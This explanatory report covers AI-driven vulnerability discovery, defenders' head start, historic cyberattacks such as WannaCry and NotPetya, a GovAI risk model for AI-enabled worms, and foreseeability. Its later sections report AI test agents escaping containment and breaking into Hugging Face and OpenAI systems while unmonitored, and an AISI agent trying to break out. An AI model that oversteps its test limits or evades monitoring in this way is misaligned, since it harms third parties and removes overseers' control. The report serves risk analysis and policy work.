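The count of 629 fixes out of 5,087 reported flaws is a fairer measure of maintainers' progress than the 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 37,966 includes every suspected flaw before anyone has checked it, and maintainers cannot repair flaws that nobody has reported to them. The 217 covers only the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. VulnCheck is still right that discovery has run far ahead of repair.

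VulnCheck, a security company, also found that the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in September to about 1,670 in November. It thinks other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. Some of the increase may only reflect Anthropic's practice of updating the ledger in batches. But if other researchers are finding these flaws, attackers with similar tools probably can too.

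So far there is little sign that attackers have made large-scale use of vulnerabilities found by AI. VulnCheck knows of attacks using only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. That could mean that most of the flaws are of little use to attackers, that the patches came in time, or that nobody has noticed the attacks.

### Whether a head start is long enough

The argument for restricted release is that defenders need a period when they have better tools than attackers. Developers give the strongest models only to vetted organisations, which find and repair as many flaws as they can. When an open-weight model reaches the same level, attackers who use it should have fewer flaws left to exploit. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US congressional subcommittee on behalf of the Frontier Model Forum, Meserole (2026) argued that defenders should be able to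 use these capabilities first.

The length of the head start depends on how soon open-weight models catch up. AISI estimated the lag by matching each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed about equally well. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched models from four months earlier on short tasks and a model from nearly seven months earlier on a simulated network. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated a similar lag of six to seven months.

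The next lag could be shorter. Kimi K3's developer planned to release its weights at the end of July 2026, less than four months after the launch of Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 could already take over the same simulated company network, though less reliably. Meserole also warns about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can transfer the stronger model's skills without its safeguards.

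Defenders may lose their exclusive access even sooner. By July, publicly available closed models had also taken over that network, so defenders' advantage at that level already depended on how well safeguards kept attackers from using those models.

The software industry's usual disclosure timetable takes up much of the head start. Whoever finds a flaw usually waits 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after the patch if the maker releases one sooner. If the maker releases a patch on day 89 and customers then get 45 days to install it, the process takes 134 days, or about 4.4 months. That is longer than AISI's lower estimate of the lag, and many customers will take more than 45 days to install the patch.

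If owners repaired half of the remaining flaws every six months, 63% of the original flaws would still be open after a four-month head start, and 45% after seven months. If they repaired half of the remaining flaws every month, about 6% would still be open after four months. Faster repair would help much more than a few extra months of restriction. Defenders can also do better than these figures suggest by fixing the most dangerous flaws first.

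Restricting access to the strongest models also shuts out some defenders. The Hacker News describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated attack tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for users without special approval and 46 for users approved for defensive work. They blocked none for users approved to test systems by attacking them, and the model completed 34. A security company can apply for that level of access, but a small water supplier with no security staff probably never will.

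In June, Anthropic planned to extend access to more infrastructure providers and maintainers of critical open-source software. This would partly answer the objection, but it would also give attackers more accounts to try to steal.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that access controls fail once models become widely available, so defenders should build their own offensive agents and keep them inside audited cyber ranges. This is more a reason for defenders to make good use of the head start they have until then than to give it up.

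*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that some capabilities may favour attackers so strongly that defenders cannot protect themselves even with better models. Hacking does not favour attackers this strongly, because defenders can fix software flaws, but a better model does not help if nobody installs the fixes.

A four-month head start for defenders still seems better than none. Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws in one version of a browser, and attackers with a later open-weight model can no longer use those flaws against anyone who has updated. But four months is too short for much of the open-source software that other products depend on.

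### Who gains, and when

Over the next year or two, AI will probably help attackers more than defenders across the economy as a whole, because it has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. Much depends on whether AI also speeds up checking and installing patches. However, AI-written patches can introduce new security risks.

The long-run outlook is better for defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage if tools can find most of a system's flaws faster than new ones appear. Developers could get closest to this by searching their code before release, when they can fix flaws without relying on customers to install updates. But old software will remain in use for years, so the benefits will arrive slowly.

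Large software makers are in the best position, especially those that run their products on their own servers and can update them centrally. They have the code, the staff and often early access to the strongest models. Anthropic reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own code. That is more than three times the number of open-source patches on Anthropic's dashboard in November. Volunteer-run projects also face a large number of discoveries but lack the staff to deal with them, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down.

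Small hospitals, utilities and local governments face the worst prospects. Meserole expects AI to affect such organisations especially strongly, because skilled attackers may once have thought them not worth the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the long-run advantage for defence assumes that companies invest in it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, an attacker can use every flaw it finds if the defender finds none.

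Most of these organisations did not write the software they use, so they depend on its makers for patches. They can install the patches promptly and make it harder for an intruder to move through their networks. If a maker has stopped issuing patches for a device, better bug-finding does little for its owner, who has to isolate the device, replace it or accept the risk.

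## How an attack on computers becomes a harm to society

An attack that locks a computer first harms the computer's owner. It harms other people if the owner was using the computer to provide a service, the service stops, and those who rely on it can't get it elsewhere in time. The loss can then spread to suppliers and customers whose own computers still work. None of these steps is certain, because a company may restore its files overnight, or patients may find another hospital nearby. The best evidence on how often one step leads to the next comes from attacks in which AI played no known part.

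### WannaCry and the English health service

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from computer to computer without further help from the attacker. On 12 May 2017, a worm called WannaCry spread around the world, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, until a security researcher triggered a "kill switch" in its code. North Korea had apparently released it to raise money. England's National Health Service (NHS) became one of the best-known victims, though it was not a specific target.

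*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used hospital records to determine how the attack affected care. The worm infected 34 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and locked staff out of records and devices such as MRI scanners. Another 46 escaped infection but suffered disruption because they took precautions or shared systems with an infected trust.

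During the week of the attack, infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day than expected from the pattern at uninfected ones. They also cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments, and five trusts diverted ambulances. However, hospital activity across England hardly changed, because other hospitals took many of the patients.

The cost depends on what one counts. Ghafur and colleagues valued the lost hospital activity at £5.9 million. The health department estimated a total of about £92 million, of which £73 million was for recovering data and restoring systems after the attack.

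The researchers found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, but they could have missed an increase of roughly a third, because an average trust had about 0.3 such deaths a day and the margin of error was about 0.1 in either direction. The study also did not count deaths on the wards or harm from late diagnosis, and at least 139 of the cancelled appointments were for patients with suspected cancer.

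A later study, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, found higher mortality in 2017 at hospitals that WannaCry had affected. The study was about data sharing and included the attack only as a background factor. The attack may not explain the higher mortality, because hospitals that neglected their software updates may have had other problems that also affected patients.

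### Deaths during ransomware attacks on American hospitals

Better evidence on deaths comes from the United States. The working paper *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) links a database of ransomware attacks to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The paper covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

A hospital under attack turns some patients away, so a simple comparison of death rates before and during an attack could mislead. The researchers therefore looked at patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack. These patients tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home, so the researchers also needed a comparison with other hospitals:

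effect = (death rate of patients present at the attack − death rate of patients discharged before it) − (the same difference at comparison hospitals)

According to the published abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), in-hospital deaths among these patients rose by 34 to 38%. The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24% in the first week and returned to its previous level within three weeks.

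The size of the effect depends on the comparison. The working paper *Hacked to Pieces*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, found an increase of 21% when comparing attacked hospitals with others in the same state, though chance could plausibly explain a result of that size (p = 0.07). It found an increase of 36% when comparing them with hospitals attacked later. The second comparison has an advantage because victims resemble one another. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that victims' yearly revenue averaged $361 million, against $222 million for other hospitals. But most of the attacks in *Hacked to Pieces* came in the last two years of the study, which left fewer later victims to compare.

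The increase was larger, at 36 to 55%, in the 31 attacks that delayed care or diverted ambulances, as one would expect if the disruption caused the additional deaths. However, McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Perhaps some of the patients who died would have died within weeks anyway, or the many unrelated deaths in that longer period hid the effect.

SecureWorld (2024) puts the total at 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years. That range is consistent with about 5,500 patients and the working paper's two estimates, 0.77 and 1.2 extra deaths per hundred. The true total is probably higher because this range excludes patients with other insurance or none.

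Deaths may not rise in proportion to the number of attacks. Hospitals near the attacked ones took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients, and McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at these neighbouring hospitals. But if several hospitals in one region lost the use of their computers in the same week, patients might have nowhere to go.

A single long attack on one health system can strain nearby hospitals. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments near a health system that was under attack for a month. Visits to the two departments rose from 6,114 in the period before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery. Waits grew longer, and more patients left without being seen.

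*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of such cases, reports that at hospitals near one victim, the share of people who survived a cardiac arrest outside hospital with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. One such survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5%, so the numbers were probably small and the true fall could be much smaller. Still, a few minutes' delay matters a great deal in a cardiac arrest, and an average over 74 attacks of very different severity could easily hide such an effect.

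### NotPetya and the companies it never infected

Hospitals can at least send patients elsewhere, but a factory waiting for a particular part often has no other source, so the loss spreads along the supply chain.

In June 2017, Russia released a worm called NotPetya against Ukraine. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. About three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine, but the worm also damaged companies elsewhere, including in Russia. It reached the shipping company Maersk through a single computer in its Ukrainian operation. Maersk came close to losing all its data, and recovered partly because a power cut in Ghana had kept one backup machine offline.

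Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, searched for credible estimates of the cost and found only one study that explained its method. That study, by Crosignani and colleagues, found that eight companies outside Ukraine that NotPetya hit directly lost a total of $1.8 billion. Compared with similar firms that had other suppliers, these companies' customers lost a further $7.3 billion in revenue, about four times as much as the companies hit directly.

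This estimate may overstate the loss to society, because some of the missing sales went to competitors or took place later. It may also understate the loss, because the study left out governments and all Ukrainian companies. A cruder method, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about Ukraine's losses, gives only $2.6 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti settle on about $10 billion for NotPetya and about $1 billion for WannaCry, and think these may be the two most expensive cyberattacks ever.

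In September 2025 an attack that did not involve a worm forced the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to shut down its systems, and production stopped for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses such events, estimated that the attack cost the country £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Many were parts suppliers with no other large customer. The government guaranteed a loan of up to £1.5 billion to help the company support its suppliers.

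### An outage without an attacker

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but many of the crashed machines could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

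The harm spread without any attack, because so many important organisations used the same product. Microsoft estimated that the update affected fewer than 1% of all Windows computers, but large companies and public services were heavily represented among them. A harm is systemic when it spreads because many people and services depend on the same systems.

Suppose that each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance of losing its computers on any given day. If the failures are independent, one hospital a day is down on average, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in a million. Now suppose instead that the hospitals lose their computers only when a product they all rely on fails, which has a 1% chance of happening on any given day. The average is still one hospital a day, but on one day in a hundred all of them are down together, so none can take another's patients.

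The outage also shows how much the harm depends on whether victims can recover. Parametrix, a company that analyses risk for insurers, estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Even if the worldwide loss was three times as large, it would be about $1,900 per computer, compared with Halstead and Righetti's estimate of $17,000 for each NotPetya infection. NotPetya destroyed data on the computers it infected, whereas CrowdStrike's update left data intact. An attacker who could reach as many machines as the update did and wanted to do damage could therefore cause a much larger loss.

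### GovAI's model of a destructive worm

Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, tried to estimate how much AI might add to this risk. They considered only worms that damage data on many computers, and only one way AI might help, by enabling more people to develop what they call elite exploits. An elite exploit works against software on more than ten million computers, requires no mistake or action by the victim, and gives the attacker a high level of control.

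They think this is the main thing most would-be attackers lack. Between 1998 and 2005, individuals with modest skills repeatedly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. Better security then made this much harder. The two worms of 2017 appeared within two months of a leak of elite exploits that America's National Security Agency had developed. Brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for such an exploit, which also suggests that few people can make one.

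The model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class i, the yearly chance of a major worm is:

pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

Capability is the chance that an attacker in the class could release such a worm. Willingness is the chance that at least one of them would do so if able. The chance of at least one attack, and the expected damage, are then:

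P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

expected damage = P × damage from one attack

AI's contribution is the expected damage with the new capability minus the expected damage without it. The model counts only the first major worm because that attack would affect later ones. It might scare organisations into improving their security or inspire imitators.

The first three columns of figures below show the authors' own middle estimates, before any help from new AI. The last column is their product.

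| Attacker | Willing | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest | Yearly chance of a worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Individual professional hacker | 85% | 0.1% | 8% | 0.007% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 6% | 33% | 0.08% |
| Team of 100 at state level | 4% | 33% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Team of 1,000 at state level | 3% | 95% | 100% | 2.9% |

States that can release a destructive worm have good reasons not to, since a worm is hard to control and may damage its author's own country, as NotPetya did. The people most willing to release one are currently the least able to. AI would be most dangerous here if it gave these people the abilities that states have.

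Halstead and Righetti use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for the damage from one attack. Before the kill switch stopped WannaCry from spreading, infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours. Another eight hours at that rate would have meant some 24 million infections and, at the same cost per computer, more than $200 billion in damage. Halstead and Righetti consider this too high, because defenders would have disconnected machines, and a company that has already shut down loses little more when its remaining computers fail. They give more weight to scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's, which run from $85 billion to $193 billion, and note that security has improved since 2017.

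### The survey and its results

The study also surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. In the first wave, in summer 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts replied. In the second, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts replied.

Respondents had to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of individual professional hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. By default, they were to assume that the AI models were open-weight and had no safeguards. On that assumption:

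- The risk model gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm.
- The respondents' median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled.
- Their median estimate of the total yearly damage from such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat the results as order-of-magnitude estimates. They surveyed experts they could easily reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. With four experts in a wave, one person changing their mind could noticeably move the median.

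The estimates of the overall risk agree, but the estimates of its parts differ widely. The paper's estimate for the willingness of ten-person hacking teams is 4%, while the median expert's is 60% and the median superforecaster's is 90%. Multiplying each group's median answers gives a yearly chance of a major worm without new AI of about 4% for the paper's authors, 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts. Multiplying medians is crude, but the spread is informative. Two such worms appeared between 2009 and 2025, a rate of about 13% a year, so the paper's inputs look somewhat low and the experts' look much too high.

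### Which input matters most

A calculation with the paper's figures shows where the result comes from. If one worm causes $40 billion in damage, which is near the middle of the paper's range on a logarithmic scale, the table's 4.2% annual chance of an attack gives an expected damage of about $1.7 billion per year.

Now raise only one number, the chance that an individual professional can develop an elite exploit, from 0.1% to 25%. For that class, the yearly chance of a worm becomes:

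0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85 = 1.7%

The chance of an attack by anyone rises to 5.8%, and expected damage rises by about $650 million. This increase is smaller than the paper's because the paper's scenario changes the capability of every class of attacker. If AI also enabled all the ten-person teams and 100-person state teams to develop such exploits, the increase would be about $2.1 billion.

One can then vary the other inputs over the ranges that the authors consider plausible, keeping to the simpler case in which only individuals gain:

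| Input | Authors' range | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness of individual professionals | 70–100% | $0.5–0.8 billion |
| Damage from one worm | $10–150 billion | $0.2–2.4 billion |
| Their ability to do the rest of the work | 1–20% | $0.1–1.6 billion |

Willingness hardly affects the estimate, because with so many individual hackers, someone is almost certain to be willing. The other two inputs can each change the estimate more than tenfold. The last input deserves the most attention, because its range reflects what hackers can do without AI. As Halstead and Righetti acknowledge, a model that can develop an elite exploit can probably also help write the rest of a worm. If that help raised the last input from 8% to 80%, the added damage would be about $6.5 billion a year instead of $650 million.

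After the leak in 2017, anyone could use the stolen exploits, yet no individual or criminal group produced a comparable worm with them. This somewhat weakens the claim that exploits are the main bottleneck. These groups and individuals may have run out of time as owners patched their computers. Or the remaining work may have been too hard for them, in which case an AI system that could only develop exploits would add less risk than one that could do the whole job moderately well.

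The model may also understate the risk from individuals. It treats everyone in a class as equally capable, so the 2% chance of doing both parts of the work (25% × 8%) is the chance that the whole class can do it. Survey respondents thought there were 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals. If instead 2% of 10,000 people could each release a worm, 200 people could do it, and only one would have to do so. According to the paper, a separate input for the number of attackers might have been better.

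### How soon, and what the model leaves out

The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both forecasts predate Claude Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now call them conservative. They did not think AI had reached this level when they wrote, because no Mythos-level model was publicly available without strong safeguards, but they found it hard to rule out that such a model would qualify. GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks on a browser and a hardened operating system make the later date look even less likely. But the attackers of autumn 2026 used only known weaknesses, so there is no public sign yet that ordinary hackers have gained this ability.

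The median respondent thought that either safeguards or a four-month head start for defenders would reduce the risk compared with releasing the model openly immediately, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

The model measures harm only in dollars. It leaves out deaths, political consequences and lasting damage to health, so a worm that closed hospitals would count mainly through lost revenue and repair costs. It also leaves out espionage, attacks on physical machinery, and worms that use AI to change their own code as they spread. The authors modelled only data-damaging worms, which they think look more worrying at first sight than other cyber threats because past ones were so costly, many people would be willing to release one, and AI could remove the main barrier.

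Halstead and Righetti warn that few published models explain how a cyber capability would lead to social harm, or how much. Without such a model, a developer cannot tell whether a high score on a hacking test means $10 million in extra damage or $10 billion. More than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts helped to set the research agenda in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The agenda's priorities include work on the link between cyber capabilities and social harm, but it is not among the ten ranked as most important.

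### Banks that share a model

Losses can spread even faster through the financial system than through a supply chain, because banks owe one another money every day. A bank that cannot make its payments leaves others short of money they were counting on.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, examines what happens if many financial firms use AI agents built on the same underlying model. As in the example of the 100 hospitals, a fault in the shared model affects every firm at once, and adding more firms does not spread the risk.

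In their analysis, a bad update and a deliberate attack do the same kind of damage, but an attacker can choose the target and the timing. A shared model is an attractive target because the attacker's possible gain grows with the number of firms that use it, while the cost of the attack may stay the same. Each firm also has too little reason to pay for prevention, since others would bear part of the loss.

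Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this shared risk and that regulators would have to limit dependence on any one model beforehand. Their numbers are illustrative, and their conclusion rests partly on the assumption that no review can stop an irreversible action in time. That assumption may hold for an agent that trades in milliseconds, but it is less convincing for large payments that a bank can delay until a person has checked them.

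## What makes a harm unanticipated

A bank that builds its agents on the same AI model as its rivals can unintentionally make the financial system fragile. It may not know which model the others chose, or its risk department may have warned of the danger and been overruled because of cost. If the banks then failed together, people would probably call the crisis unanticipated in either case, even though a bank whose risk department had warned of it did anticipate it.

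### Unintended, unforeseen, unforeseeable, ignored

A harm is unanticipated, or unforeseen, if the people who acted did not expect it, whether or not anybody could have foreseen it. It is unforeseeable if they could not have expected it even with reasonable effort and everything known at the time. It is foreseen but ignored if they knew it was a real possibility and went ahead without doing much about it. A harm is unintended if nobody aimed at it.

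Unforeseen harms are always unintended, because nobody can intend a harm they do not expect, but many unintended harms are foreseen. For example, a ransomware gang may not want patients to die, yet still attack a hospital because it knows that delays there are dangerous.

These labels apply to a particular person at a particular time. Most NHS hospital staff did not expect WannaCry. But *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (National Audit Office, 2017) found that the health service's digital agency had told trusts in March and April to install the patch that would have protected them. The agency had foreseen this kind of attack, and so had any trust that read the alert and ignored it.

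Whether a harm was foreseeable also depends on how specifically it is described. Officials could foresee that a worm might get into unpatched hospital computers, but not that it would arrive on 12 May or that a researcher would stumble on a way to stop it. Many arguments about whether someone should have seen an attack coming are about how specifically to describe the attack.

### Merton's five causes and the Morris worm

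In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why deliberate actions so often have results that nobody expected. One is ignorance, which people may not have time to remedy. Another is error, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. A third, which Merton called "imperious immediacy of interest", is that people want the immediate result so much that they do not consider any others.

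Merton's fourth cause is basic values. People may feel bound to act a certain way regardless of the consequences, and those consequences can undermine the values themselves. For example, Protestant asceticism encouraged hard work and thrift, which produced wealth that weakened the asceticism. His last cause is the self-defeating prediction. He thought Marx's forecast of growing misery had encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the trend Marx had predicted.

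The Morris worm is a good test of this list because a court examined what its author meant to do. In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the early internet. According to the appeal judgment, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how poor network security was. He meant the worm to spread widely but use so little computing time that it would not interfere with normal work. Several copies on one machine would slow it down, so the worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris feared that administrators would defeat the worm by making their computers falsely report that they had one, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway one in every seven times it received that response.

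Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine. On average, one in seven visits to an infected computer would add another copy, so 700 visits would add 100. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped responding. A common rough estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

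Error explains most of this, because Morris had worried about the right problem but got a number wrong. Ignorance contributed, though he could have reduced it by first testing the worm on a few isolated machines. The one-in-seven rule also looks like imperious immediacy, since he was focused on keeping the worm running, but that is a guess about his state of mind. Merton's other two causes, basic values and self-defeating predictions, fit poorly. Morris may have thought it right to expose bad security, but there is little sign that he felt bound to do so whatever the consequences, and he had made no public prediction that people could react to.

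Morris therefore neither intended nor foresaw the damage, though it was foreseeable. The court held that the prosecution had to prove only that he meant to access the computers without authority, not that he meant to damage anything. He was convicted and sentenced to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Merton also warned that unanticipated results are not necessarily bad. For example, the power cut in Ghana that preserved Maersk's data during the NotPetya attack was as unexpected as the attack.

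### Who acts, and whether they mean it

Merton's causes explain why someone is surprised, but not who should have prevented the harm. Discussions of AI often divide risks into misuse, where a person uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) add a third category, structure, which covers how a technology changes the situation in which people act. They object that the usual division focuses on the last step before the harm, when the chain of causes is often much longer.

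*TASRA* (2023), by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, gives a finer classification of the risks that AI and other algorithms pose to whole societies. Critch and Russell sort risks by whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act together, and whether they intend the harm. They borrow the method from safety engineers, who use decision trees that cover every possible case. The cyber examples in the table come from neither paper.

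| Type in *TASRA* | Who acts, and how | Cyber example | Zwetsloot and Dafoe's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many parties, none of them mainly responsible | Banks separately choose the same AI model and can then fail together | Structure |
| Bigger than expected | A developer whose system has effects on a scale it did not expect | OpenAI's agents leave a security test and break into Hugging Face | Accident |
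| Worse than expected | A developer whose system was meant to do good on a large scale | CrowdStrike's faulty update crashes millions of computers | Accident |
| Wilful indifference | A developer that does not care about the harm | A company keeps selling a device that it knows it will never patch (invented case) | Accident or structure |
| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals | The 3AM group partly automates attacks on schools | Misuse |
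| State weaponisation | Governments | Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state use Claude | Misuse |

Critch and Russell's example of diffused responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off American shares within minutes. Their story about an impact bigger than expected is closer to hacking. In it, a company generates a large collection of hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks. Companies that test AI agents for hacking skills take a similar risk, because they have to let the agents use abilities that would do damage outside the test.

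Critch and Russell also point out that the right behaviour for a system depends on how many copies are running. A program that persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park does no harm, but a million copies doing the same would produce a dangerous crowd. Morris failed to account for the combined effect of the copies of his worm.

A deliberate attack can cause as much unanticipated harm as an accident, so the classification is a better guide to who should act than to whether anyone anticipated the harm. NotPetya, for example, belongs under state weaponisation, but Russia presumably did not plan the damage to its own companies, and the losses along supply chains are structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense.

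### What the law expects people to foresee

To win a negligence case, a victim usually has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took too little care, and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen it, so a company cannot escape liability just because it never looked for the risk.

Courts have also had to decide how exact this foresight must be. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), oil from a ship spread across Sydney Harbour and caught fire after welding work nearby. The judges accepted that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water, so the operators were not liable for the fire. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy suffered burns when one fell in and exploded. The boy won because burns from a lamp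 were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

By that reasoning, a developer whose agent breaks into a company could be liable if break-ins of that kind were foreseeable, even if nobody could have guessed which company. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was foreseeable.

A foreseeable harm may still be too unlikely to justify much expense. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the trade-off as a formula in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which:

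B < P × L

A precaution is worth taking when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). For example, a company should spend $1 million to remove a 1% chance of a $200 million loss, because the expected loss is $2 million. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, and nobody has good ones for AI.

Some victims get no compensation even when their loss was easy to foresee. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory. An English court awarded compensation for the metal that spoiled in the furnace, but not for the profit on metal the factory couldn't process during the outage. Many losses from cyberattacks are like that lost profit. If a contractor's carelessness let attackers shut down a carmaker, the carmaker's parts suppliers would usually have no negligence claim against the contractor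 for lost sales.

The EU's AI Act uses foreseeability to determine which risks a developer must look for before anyone suffers harm. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely through the companies that build on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers must assess and reduce such risks, and a Code of Practice gives the details.

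The word "foreseeable" is reasonable here because a regulator can hardly order a company to assess a harm that nobody can describe. But what counts as foreseeable changes with experience. After the summer of 2026, no developer could credibly claim that an agent leaving its test environment was unforeseeable.

### OpenAI's "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed four categories of catastrophic risk, including cybersecurity, but acknowledged that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It therefore added a programme of work on "unknown unknowns". Aleksander Madry, who led the team responsible, told US senators in a statement that these were risks "that we might not yet realize we should be tracking". His team was to watch for new risks and argue for adding them to the list.

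OpenAI's framework included a sample scorecard with invented ratings, in which unknown unknowns had their own row and were rated Low both before and after safeguards. OpenAI gave examples of evidence that might support the ratings for the four known categories, but none for unknown unknowns. Such evidence is hard to think of, because Low meant that a risk was not yet a significant problem, and nobody can establish that about a risk before it has been identified.

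In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework and dropped the category. The new version's list of twelve key changes does not mention the removal. A risk must now meet five criteria to be tracked. Among other things, someone must be able to identify a causal path to severe harm and measure the capability behind it, and by definition nobody can do either for an unknown risk. OpenAI still reviews its categories periodically. It also added "research categories" for concerns that it considers not yet ready for tracking, such as a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, but these are risks that somebody has already thought of.

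The 2025 framework also warned that a model with strong cyber skills that could act alone for long periods might get past the isolation and monitoring around it, and that OpenAI could then lose the ability to track all other risks. Fifteen months later, agents in a security test compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. OpenAI had foreseen this kind of harm but misjudged the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. In Merton's terms this was error rather than ignorance, so a row for unknown unknowns would probably not have prevented it.

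OpenAI's later plans rely less on a complete list. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before certain training continues. It concedes that these arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes containing models during research, monitoring them closely in internal use and adding further protections for release. Containment can limit a harm that nobody has listed, so it serves part of the old category's purpose.

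### How there can be evidence for a harm nobody has thought of

Nobody can test a model for a harm that has not occurred to anyone. But it is possible to estimate how often harms of new kinds turn up without knowing what the next one will be. Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species they have not yet seen. The statistician I. J. Good published a solution in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's:

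chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total number of cases

Suppose a developer has recorded 200 incidents involving its agents, and 30 of them are each the only one of its kind. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is then about 15%, which is those 30 incidents divided by the total. If there were only two such incidents, it would be about 1%. This estimate assumes that future incidents arise in the same way as past ones, so it will probably be too low when a much more capable model comes out. It also depends on how finely people sort the incidents. If each incident gets its own category, every incident will count as new, so the developer should set the categories beforehand.

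Near misses add cases without anyone suffering the full harm. How to interpret them depends on why the harm did not happen. When one of AISI's test agents tried to break out, a security alert went off, which is partly evidence that the alarm works. Maersk's backup survived by luck, so its survival is no reassurance about the next attack. A rise in recorded near misses may also be due only to people starting to look for them.

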